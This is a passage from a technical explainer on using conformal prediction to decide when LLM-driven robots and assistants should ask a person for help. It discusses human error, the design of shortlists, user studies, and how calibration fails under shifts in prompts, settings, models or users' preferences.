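The missions in this test were also clear. An instruction to pick up the yellow ball leaves no doubt about what the person wants, so if the robot asks for help, the fault lies with the model, and training can remove the request. But "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when there is more than one bowl, and penalizing the model's second choice might teach it to hide that ambiguity. Better prompts carry less risk of this when their examples include ambiguous instructions, as in Liang and colleagues' introspective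 planning.

### Asking the model again with fewer options

Vishwakarma and colleagues also propose a method that works more like a student ruling out wrong answers in an exam. They call it conformal revision of questions, or CROQ:

1. The model answers the question, and the program forms a prediction set.
2. If the set is empty, has one option or still has all of them, the program keeps the model's first answer.
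3. Otherwise, the program removes the options outside the set, relabels the rest from A onwards and asks the model again.

The idea comes from a test with 15-option versions of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers removed wrong options at random, one at a time, and asked three models again after each removal. Accuracy rose almost every time. The full experiments also covered MMLU and the choice of software tools. In these experiments, CROQ improved accuracy over asking once. The improvement was larger with CP-OPT's scores because they produce smaller sets, which leave fewer options in the second question.

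An invented example shows when asking the model a second time improves accuracy. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions have sets of intermediate size, that 570 of these sets contain the right answer, and that the model's first answer was right on 360 of the 600 questions. For accuracy to improve, the second answer must be right in more than 360 of the 570 cases, or about 63%. If it is right in 70% of them, the model gains 39 correct answers.

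Vishwakarma and colleagues describe the risk that the set leaves out the right option, so that the model can no longer choose it. If the set is built from the model's own letter probabilities, this loses no correct answers compared with asking once. Any set that isn't empty contains the model's top option, so if the right option is missing, the first answer was already wrong. A correct answer can still be lost if the model switches to a wrong option when asked again. With CP-OPT or another model's scores, the set can also leave out a right answer that the model would have chosen.

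CROQ needs no training, only a calibration set and one extra call for each revised question. The program can also shorten the list using scores that take less compute, such as the similarity between the question and each option, which helps when there are very many options. But the coverage guarantee applies to the first shortlist, not to how often the second answer is right. In its basic form, CROQ also answers every question without asking a person.

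To reduce requests under this rule, a developer would also have to apply a threshold to the second answer. The original tau would be wrong for this because shortening the list raises the remaining scores, even if the model has learned nothing from the shorter list. If only the two bowls remain, at 0.48 and 0.41, dividing by their total turns these into 0.54 and 0.46.

The developer could instead run both steps on a fresh set of calibration questions and compute a new tau from the final probabilities. If the first step removed the right option, its probability would count as zero. The final sets would then have the usual guarantee. The first step must remove the right option less often than the final alpha allows, or the new tau would fall to zero. For a final alpha of 5%, the developer might run the first step at 2%. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that if a program repeats the process over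 several rounds, each round needs higher coverage than the final target.

Ruling out options helps when the model has the knowledge to choose but the wrong options distract it. It can't help much with the two bowls, because a shorter list gives the model no new information about which bowl the person meant.

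## What does the person do with the options, and what if they err?

When the model can't tell which bowl someone meant, the system has to ask, and whether the task succeeds depends on the answer. KnowNo's guarantee of task success assumes that the answer is always right. People mishear questions, press the wrong button or don't know the answer, so tasks succeed less often than guaranteed.

### When the helper is sometimes wrong

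A task can succeed in two ways: the system acts alone and is right, or it asks and the person answers correctly.

P(success) = P(one option, right) + P(ask) × P(person right, given a request)

The invented robot was right on 50 of its 60 unaided instructions and had the right option on all 40 of its shortlists. With a perfect helper, 90 of its 100 tasks succeed, which meets the target for an alpha of 10%. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, 36 of the 40 requests are answered correctly and 86 tasks succeed, although coverage is still 90%.

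If the person can only choose from the shortlist, the shortfall is their error rate multiplied by the share of tasks in which they receive a shortlist containing the right option. Here that is 10% × 40%, or four percentage points. The shortfall therefore grows as the system asks more often. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. KnowNo asked for help on 58% of steps in its food-sorting trials, so a person who answered one request in ten wrongly would make at least one mistake in about 16% of three-step tasks.

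Lowering alpha doesn't always make up for this. The table applies the formula to the pre-debate physics results from *From Debate to Decision*. It assumes that the person can give any answer and is equally accurate at every setting.

| Setting | Success if the person is always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Alpha 1% | 100% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
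| Alpha 5% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Alpha 10% | 94.6% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Never ask | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Asking more often never lowers the success rate if the person is always right, but if the person is right 90% of the time, tightening alpha from 5% to 1% lowers it by 3.6 points. The stricter setting sends the person another 438 of every 1,000 questions, and the models had answered 98% of those correctly. Asking helps only when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

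A developer who wants to use this formula has to measure the person's accuracy on the cases the system would send them, which may be harder than average. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people working without help also did worse on cases where the model's prediction sets were larger. Someone who is right on 90% of all cases may be right on far fewer of those the system sends them.

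How accurately people answer also depends on what the system asks about. The person who wants lunch heated knows which bowl they meant, so they will err only if they misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. But a reviewer who receives a physics question may not know the answer.

One remedy is to ask more than one person. If three people each answer correctly 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right at least 97% of the time. The invented robot would then complete about 89 tasks, still one short of the target, with three times the human effort. People who find the same cases hard won't err independently, so the real gain would be smaller. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes a way to use the options in the prediction set to choose which experts to consult. This method improved accuracy more than simpler selection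 methods did.

### A shortlist or an open question

The system can ask "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" or "which bowl do you want, and where?" A shortlist takes less effort to answer, and it reminds the person of options they might have overlooked. But it can also leave out the right option, in which case one of three things happens:

- The person stops the system, as in KnowNo. Nothing goes wrong, but the task remains undone.
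- The person supplies another answer. The task can still succeed, but only if the interface accepts answers that are not on the list.
- The person picks a wrong option from the list. The system then takes a wrong action with a human's approval.

The second version of the invented robot shows how much this matters. It was right on 57 of its 60 unaided instructions, but only 33 of its 40 shortlists contained the right option. If the person must choose from the shortlist and does so correctly 90% of the time when the right option is there, about 30 requests succeed, for a total of 87 tasks. If the robot asks an open question and the person is still right 90% of the time, 36 requests succeed, for a total of 93. In general, a closed shortlist is better than an open question only if

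P(right option on the shortlist) × P(person picks it) > P(person right on the open question)

For this robot, a person who picked the right option whenever the shortlist included it would succeed on 82.5% of requests. The closed shortlist therefore helps only people who would answer an open question correctly less than 82.5% of the time.

A person can also misjudge how far to trust a shortlist. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that readers sometimes assume the coverage rate applies to the particular set in front of them. For this robot, coverage is 90% over all instructions, but only 82.5% over the shortlists that a person sees.

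Hullman and colleagues also argue that a prediction set doesn't help a person choose among its options. A set containing both bowls looks the same whether their probabilities are 0.48 and 0.41 or 0.65 and 0.31. A system could also show the probabilities, but they may be inaccurate, and the most probable option isn't always the best choice. For example, a doctor may reasonably act on a less likely diagnosis if missing it would be much more dangerous.

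Giving no suggestion can also change how people decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on 45 hospital cases. Some worked alone, some saw every prediction from an AI model, and some saw its predictions with potentially harmful ones withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the overall damage from following bad advice, but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is present. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so their filter was better than any real system could have. A system that sends an empty set to a person also withholds its suggestions, and its developer shouldn't assume that the person will decide as they would have without the system.

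### Should people be free to leave the set?

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, a 2022 paper, proposed making experts choose from the prediction set and tested the idea in simulations. The argument for this restriction is that people are bad at judging when to trust a model, and they would have to make that judgment if they could choose an answer outside the set. With the restriction, the developer can control how often the set omits the correct answer by choosing alpha.

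Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the restriction on 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers. Participants sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "chair", "truck" and "bear". An image classifier supplied the prediction sets. It was right on 84.8% of the images, and people working alone were right on 76.0%. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and pick any remaining category.

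People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of alpha. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez attribute this to the lenient version, where participants seldom found the right label when the set lacked it, and more often failed to choose it when the set contained it. This explanation is incomplete, because some of those failures were wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version also allows.

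The strict version is close to the rule for when a system should act alone, because a set with one option leaves the participant no choice and the classifier has in effect decided. The lenient version lets people overrule it. The experiment therefore offers some evidence for letting the system act on one-option sets when the model is more accurate than the people who would check it. In both versions, participants could choose from all the categories when the set was empty.

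The researchers also looked for the alpha at which people were most accurate, instead of fixing a coverage target. They assumed that a person who finds the right label in a set would also find it in any smaller set that contains it, and that a person who misses it would also miss it in any larger set. One answer therefore shows whether the person would have been right at many other values of alpha, and this covers at least half of the remaining values if the program always tests the middle one. On average, the results fit the assumption. Except on very easy images, people chose the right label more often when a set containing it was smaller.

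### Do prediction sets make people more accurate?

Cresswell and colleagues gave people prediction sets, lists of the model's top three answers, or no help. They ran three tasks with 50 people per group in each, and registered their analysis in advance. The sets and the top-three lists contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets were shorter on average and varied in size. Participants could choose any answer, including one outside the set or list they saw.

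The table gives the effect of the sets as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. A value of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | Model's top answer right | Average set size | Sets against no help | Sets against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects seen for 0.22 seconds | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
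| Naming the emotion in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with the top three. People with sets were clearly faster than the other groups only at classifying names.

On both text tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the answers of people who were shown prediction sets, so a human's approval doesn't prove that an answer is better. A system may still have reason to ask these people, because the model's accuracy is an average that includes the easy cases. For some kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people shown sets also tended to do worse than people without help.

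Participants chose from the set about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should. On the object task, for example, they had been told that the sets contained the right answer 94% of the time, and they chose from them 95% of the time. But they could match the overall rate and still choose outside the set on the wrong occasions.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) reported results less favourable to prediction sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They split 600 people equally into four groups and asked each person to label 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Overall accuracy was 41% for the group that saw no predictions, 63% for the group that saw the model's top answer, 64% for the group that saw its top ten and 66% for the group that saw a prediction set, so nearly all of the benefit came from having any prediction.

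The size of the set mattered more. On hard but undistorted images, participants were right 74% of the time when the sets held eight labels on average, and 53% of the time when they held about 51. The right label was in the set for 90% of the images in both groups. When participants with sets answered wrongly on undistorted images, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

Three-quarters of the images each person saw had artificial blur, snow or frost. On the hardest of these, the sets held 91 labels on average and again contained the right one 90% of the time. Participants with sets chose the right label 51% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who had no predictions, so the sets gave no measurable help despite their high coverage.

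### What carries over to language models?

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. The two text tasks in Cresswell and colleagues' study used RoBERTa, a small language model trained to assign labels, rather than a modern system that drafts its own options and can explain them.

The finding that people choose better from shorter lists probably also applies to language-model systems, since it concerns the person choosing and not the model. But these systems usually start with four to ten options, so they can't produce sets of 91.

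The measured benefit of prediction sets is less likely to carry over. Cresswell and colleagues found that sets helped people most when they had only one option. Under this rule, the model acts alone in those cases, so people would see only the larger sets, which helped less. An experiment on this rule would have to measure accuracy on the larger sets separately.

The participants were also members of the public labelling things for small payments. They had no personal preference about the answer, unlike the owner of the two bowls, and no professional training, unlike a doctor. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how often a robot's owner would answer wrongly.

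A language model can also give reasons for its suggestions, which may make a wrong option more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited its sources, and on some questions both the answer and the citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to accept false answers. They saw only one answer to each question, so the result doesn't show whether a second option would have made them more careful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people ChatGPT-5's answers to law-school admission questions with explanations or stated probabilities, but did not use calibrated prediction sets either.

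### When the set misleads someone who would have been right

A prediction set can raise a person's average accuracy and still cause mistakes they would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. Nobody can observe it directly, because judging a case once, with or without the set, can affect how the person judges it a second time.

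Straitouri and colleagues study systems that make people choose from the set, and they estimate harm with the same assumption about smaller sets. Working alone is like choosing from a set that contains every option. If a person finds the right option there, the assumption implies that they would also find it in any smaller set that includes it. The set can then harm them only by leaving it out:

harm = P(person right alone, and right option outside the set)

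Suppose a person working alone is right on 76 of 100 cases, and the sets leave out the right option in ten of the 100. If the person would have been right on seven of those ten, the harm is 7%. A developer can calculate this figure from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

The assumption concerns what a particular person would have done, so no experiment can confirm it. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that people do at least as well on average with a smaller set that contains the right option, but this gives only a range for the harm. In the example, the person would have been wrong alone on 24 cases, and the set contains the right option in 21 of these. Under this assumption, people make no more errors on average with such sets than alone, so the sets can mislead them in at most 21 further cases. The harm is therefore between 7% and 28%.

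Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control to find thresholds that keep average harm below a chosen level. They found a trade-off between harm and accuracy using answers from two human-subject studies. Smaller sets make the choice easier but leave out the right option more often, so the most accurate setting may harm more people than a user will accept.

Acting alone can cause the same kind of harm. The first invented robot took ten wrong actions without asking. A person who is right 90% of the time would have chosen correctly in about nine of those cases. The robot was also right in some cases where the person would have erred, but too few to make up the difference. Together they complete 86 tasks, whereas the person alone would have completed 90. In return, the person makes only 40 decisions instead of 100.

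### Building the set together

The person can also give their own options before seeing the model's. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts from a person's list, removes unlikely options and adds others the person may have missed. The user sets two limits:

P(right option not in final set, given that it was on the person's list) ≤ ε

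P(right option not in final set, given that it was not on the person's list) ≤ δ

One requirement limits counterfactual harm, which here means losing a right option that the person had proposed. A second ensures that the model adds a minimum number of the right options the person missed. The best set uses one threshold for options the person proposed and another for the rest. Suppose a proposed option needs a probability of 0.05 to stay, and any other option needs 0.40 to enter. A doctor proposes diagnoses A and B, and the model gives A 0.03, B 0.30, C 0.55 and D 0.12. The final set contains B and C.

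The developer computes the two thresholds by splitting the calibration cases by whether the person's list contained the right answer, then applying the usual conformal calculation to each group. If people's lists contain the right answer 80% of the time, ε is 5%, and δ is 40%, then overall coverage is at least 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88%.

In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, suitable limits produced joint sets with higher coverage, smaller size or both, compared with the person's or the model's sets alone. Someone still has to choose from the joint set. The method also needs a person's list for every case, so it doesn't reduce how often people are asked. A system that acts alone on clear cases could use the method for the rest, with both thresholds calibrated on cases it would send to a person.

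People may change their lists as they learn what the model is good at. The old calibration cases would then no longer represent the new ones, so the researchers also offer a version that adjusts the thresholds after each case, once the right answer is known.

A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends this to a conversation. Fifty people each completed 20 trials. In each trial, they saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of one kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash analyzed a noisier version of the image, and the program turned Gemini's probabilities into a prediction set. The participants then looked again for half a second and could revise their range.

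The set strongly influenced what people did. In the version with a 5% harm limit, participants whose range had included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the model's sets kept it, and in 35.3% when a set left it out. In another version, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the set included it and in 6.4% when it did not. Some of these differences may exist because the model and the participants struggled with the same images. However, people randomly assigned to a looser harm limit abandoned right answers more often, which suggests that the sets caused some of the change.

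Even when the set included the right number, nearly two-thirds of the people who had missed it still left it out of their final range, so including the right answer doesn't help a person who fails to recognize it.

### Attention when requests are frequent

None of these experiments tested whether people answer less carefully when a system asks them often. Participants answered every case, one after another, and didn't have to stop other work to do so. The studies also didn't compare a system that asks for help on a tenth of its decisions with one that asks on most of them.

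People rely heavily on the options they receive. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of the participants with prediction sets took all their answers to undistorted images from the sets, although they were free to search all 1,000 labels. Two untested guesses are that a person who answers many requests a day might become quicker to accept the first plausible option, and that someone who rarely receives a request might have lost track of what the system is doing.

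If frequent requests make people careless, the best alpha changes. The physics system asks for help on 308 of every 1,000 questions at an alpha of 10%, and on 522 at an alpha of 5%. Suppose the person answers 95% of requests correctly at the higher alpha but only 85% at the lower one. Overall success would be 93.1% at the higher alpha and 91.4% at the lower. A developer who tested the person's accuracy only at the higher alpha would wrongly expect the lower one to do better.

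## When does the guarantee stop holding in use?

The coverage guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues designed their robot trials to meet this condition, but nothing ensures it for a robot in someone's home. People ask the robot for new things, its developer rewrites the prompt or replaces the model, and the household's tastes change. The threshold, tau, stays the same until someone recomputes it.

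### Falling probabilities under a fixed threshold

Suppose a developer has set tau at 0.40 for a target error level (alpha) of 20%. The table shows made-up probabilities of the right option for ten instructions from the household that supplied the calibration cases and ten from a new household.

| Household | Probability of the right option | Covered at tau = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.42, 0.30, 0.15 | 8 of 10 |
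| New | 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.37, 0.28, 0.19, 0.08 | 6 of 10 |

Two more right options now fall below the threshold, so coverage drops from 80% to 60%. Tau would have to be 0.28 to cover eight of the new instructions.

When the right option loses probability, whether the robot makes more mistakes depends on which options gain it. In the seventh new case, the right option has 0.37. If one wrong option has 0.55, the set contains only that option and the robot acts on it. If three wrong options have 0.21 each, the set is empty and the robot asks. The help rate can therefore rise, fall or stay the same while coverage drops, so an owner who only counts the robot's questions may not notice the drop.

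### New kinds of task

In an early test with LLaMA-13B, Kumar and colleagues computed the threshold on one exam subject and applied it to another. The sets were supposed to contain the right answer for 90% of questions, but with a threshold from high school computer science, they did so for only about 83% of business ethics questions. Coverage was closer to 90% between related subjects on which the model was similarly accurate, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology. Some subjects had only about 100 questions, so the 83% could be off by several points.

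Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on 16 open models, using 272 pairs of calibration and test subjects drawn from 17 subjects. Every model's coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. This evidence is much broader, but it also comes from older models, such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B.

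The mismatch can exist from the first day. Mouzouni warns that calibration cases picked by hand to emphasize difficult ones may differ systematically from real cases. Calibration cases that are harder than real ones make tau too low, so the robot asks too often, while easier ones make tau too high, so it acts when it should ask.

### Changed prompts, settings and models

A new prompt can change the model's probabilities even if the tasks stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studied a rule for when a model should answer or abstain, meant to keep the error rate among its answers below 10%. When the researchers reworded the prompt in formal academic language, the original threshold still worked, with an error rate of 7.8%. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, that threshold let through too many wrong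 answers. A new threshold, computed from a few hundred labelled examples with the reasoning prompt, brought the error rate down to 6.7%.

Scores can change even when the model and prompt do not. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often adjust. Temperature makes a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, and quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5 with strong quantization. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, but 63.9% when it used any of 11 other combinations, with a worst result of 50.8%.

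A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two bowls have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 at a temperature of 1. With tau at 0.30, the robot asks which one the person meant. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78 and 0.22, and the robot acts without asking, although it has no new information about the bowls.

The same mismatch left coverage far below the target for some models and datasets, but slightly below or even above it for others, so a developer can't correct for it with a standard margin. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested one cautious remedy, which is to compute the threshold tau for every combination of settings the system might use and apply the lowest. Coverage then reaches the target under each combination, but the sets are larger and the robot asks a human more often.

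Updating the model can reduce coverage even more. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained models on a series of new tasks and kept testing them on the earlier ones with the old thresholds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61%. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem.

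An update can lower the second-ranked option's probability below the threshold without changing the model's top answer. Suppose the threshold, tau, is 0.40 and the right option is in second place with a probability of 0.42. If an update lowers that probability to 0.20, accuracy doesn't change, but the person no longer sees the right option.

Shihab and colleagues compared several ways of recalibrating Llama-3 8B after a mixed series of tasks. The target was 90% coverage.

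| Threshold | Average loss of coverage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| One new threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 stored cases | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh cases | 1.1 |

The developer can reuse stored cases with little work because their labels are still correct. If the new model has never trained on those cases, the developer only has to run it on them and compute tau again. This is harder for a system like KnowNo, where the model drafts the options, because a person has to mark the right option on each list the new model writes.

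Other agents' answers in the prompt can also shift a model's scores and invalidate the calibration, as Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*.

### When people want something else

Calibration also relies on somebody's judgement of which option was right. Suppose that most people who asked for "a drink" during calibration wanted a Coke, and that the model gives Coke a probability of 0.70 and water 0.10. If the household has given up sugar a year later, the robot, with tau at 0.40, still brings a Coke without asking.

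The instructions and the model's probabilities have not changed, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Running the stored cases again would only produce the old threshold, because their labels are out of date. The developer needs new labels from the people who now use the robot. The same problem arises on the first day if hired staff label the cases and their preferences differ from the users'.

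### Groups that the average hides

Coverage can be right on average and still be poor for some kinds of cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 instructions are easy and have 95% coverage, while the other 100 are hard and have 45%. The sets contain the right option in 855 + 45 = 900 cases, so overall coverage is 90%. If the share of hard instructions later rises from 10% to 30%, overall coverage drops to 80%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

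*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in long answers. The method removes uncertain claims from an answer, and the answer counts as covered if all the remaining claims are correct. The table gives coverage for Gemma-3 12B, with a target of 80%.

| Topic | One threshold for all topics | A threshold for each topic | Adjusted to each prompt |
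|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

With one threshold, coverage averaged 80% across the eight topics, so an overall check would have shown no problem, even though more than a third of the answers about artworks still contained a false claim. The researchers found similar differences on multiple-choice questions with the older Llama-2-7B. Coverage was too high in professional medicine and too low in clinical knowledge, two subjects that a developer might well have grouped together.

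Group-wise calibration, which computes a separate tau for each group, corrected most of these differences. It also protects against a change in the mix of groups, because each group keeps its own coverage however common it becomes. But the system must know which group a new case belongs to, and the method needs calibration data for each group. Rubashevskii and colleagues, who generated 300 answers per topic, say that several hundred are necessary. Labelling eight groups of 400 single decisions at KnowNo's pace would take about 12 hours.

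Their own method doesn't require knowing the topic. A small neural network learns to estimate from a prompt's text how high the scores tend to be for similar prompts, and the program divides each score by this estimate before calibrating. This reduced the average deviation from the target from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points. However, the method guarantees only the overall coverage, and the network needs its own labelled cases.

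*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses unknown changes in the mix of groups. Its method uses a classifier to estimate which group each case belongs to, and the coverage guarantee holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough.

A developer can't keep dividing the groups until every instruction has its own threshold, because a particular instruction in a particular kitchen may occur only once. Vovk's proof shows that, without further assumptions, a guarantee for each case would mean keeping nearly the whole list. The developer can shorten the list only by assuming something more, such as that instructions with similar meanings have similar scores.

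### Giving relevant cases more weight

If the new instructions differ from the old ones only in how common each kind is, the developer may not need new labels. Weighted conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), gives each calibration case a weight:

weight = how common such cases are now / how common they were in calibration

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cases were about drinks and 20 were about bowls. With alpha at 10%, tau was 0.40, and the prediction sets left out the right option in four drink cases (5%) and five bowl cases (25%). In the new household, half the instructions are about bowls, so the sets would miss the right option about 15% of the time. To match the new mix, each bowl case gets a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and each drink case gets 0.50/0.80 = 0.625.

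The program lowers tau until the missed cases make up no more than 10% of the total weight. To be safe, it also counts the new case as a miss. Suppose a tau of 0.25 misses two drink cases and two bowl cases. For a new instruction about a bowl, the missed share is

(2 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 + 2.5) / (100 + 2.5) = 8.5%

so this threshold is low enough.

The method requires that a given instruction has the same chance of meaning each option as it did during calibration. The calibration set must also contain some cases of every kind that now occurs, because weighting can't make up for having no bowl cases. The weights are hard to estimate for real prompts because real prompts vary in so many ways. If a new case gets an enormous weight, the prediction set has to include every option.

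Lin and colleagues adapted the method to language models:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish the calibration prompts from a batch of new ones.
3. Each calibration case gets a weight based on the odds that the classifier would take it for a new prompt. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, a case that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
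4. The program computes one tau for the whole batch. It uses the largest calibration weight in place of the new case's own weight, which prevents extreme values.

In tests on pairs of subjects, this raised median coverage for all 16 models. It helped most where ordinary calibration had fallen furthest short, and made the sets somewhat larger. The developer needs a batch of prompts from the new setting, but no labels for them. The guarantee is weaker than the usual one because coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between the two settings. The developer can't measure that difference without labels.

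Weighting doesn't help if the model or the users' wishes have changed but the prompts have not. The classifier then can't distinguish old prompts from new ones, so all the weights are close to one and tau stays about the same.

### Scores from inside the model

Another approach is to look for a score that changes less between settings. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its output probabilities come only from the last one. Wang and colleagues use all the layers. For each sampled answer, they calculate

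information = Σ over layers [H(answer, without the question) − H(answer, with the question)]

where H is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, with p estimated at that layer. The result is high if the question makes the answer much more probable. The program rescales this figure, averages it over the samples that gave the same answer, and combines it in equal parts with how often that answer appeared.

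They tested five open models on MMLU-Pro, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Their method left the right answer out of 11.9% of sets on average, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an earlier method that relies on the models' outputs. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 options instead of 2.17, so the gain didn't come from adding more options. Both figures improved for every model.

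Wang and colleagues don't claim that their score restores the guarantee when the subject changes. The score also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models generally don't give.

### Updating the threshold from feedback

A system can also adjust tau as it works, and Shihab and colleagues point to adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) as a way to do this. For example, with alpha at 20%, a simple version raises tau by 0.002 whenever the set contains the right option and lowers it by 0.008 whenever it does not. If one set in five misses the right option, the changes cancel out. If more than one in five miss it, tau falls.

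This scheme doesn't depend on why the scores changed, so it can respond to a new model as well as to new tastes. But it responds only after mistakes. In the new household from the first table, where 40% of the sets miss the right option, tau would at first fall by an average of 0.002 per instruction. Lowering tau from 0.40 to 0.28 would take more than 60 instructions, because the fall slows as coverage improves.

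The program also needs the right option for each case. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer shows whether the set contained that option, but nobody provides this information when the robot acts alone.

Adjusting tau using only the requests for help can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose alpha is 10% and the robot receives 1,000 instructions. It acts alone on 600 and gets 90 of them wrong. It asks a person about the other 400, and 20 of those sets lack the right option. In total, 110 sets (11%) miss, so tau should fall slightly. But the miss rate among the 400 requests is only 5%, so the program would raise tau, and the robot would probably act alone more often.

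Someone therefore has to audit some of the cases that the robot settled alone. If a person checks a random 60 of the 600, they will find about nine errors. The program counts each audited case ten times, which gives an estimate of 90 errors. The audits add 60 decisions to the person's 400 requests, or 15% more work. Chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 28 errors in either direction, so an audit of this size would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one.

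The audited cases must be chosen at random, not drawn from complaints, because people report only the mistakes they notice. An audit happens after the robot has acted, so it can improve the threshold for later instructions but can't stop the robot from putting the metal bowl in the microwave the first time.
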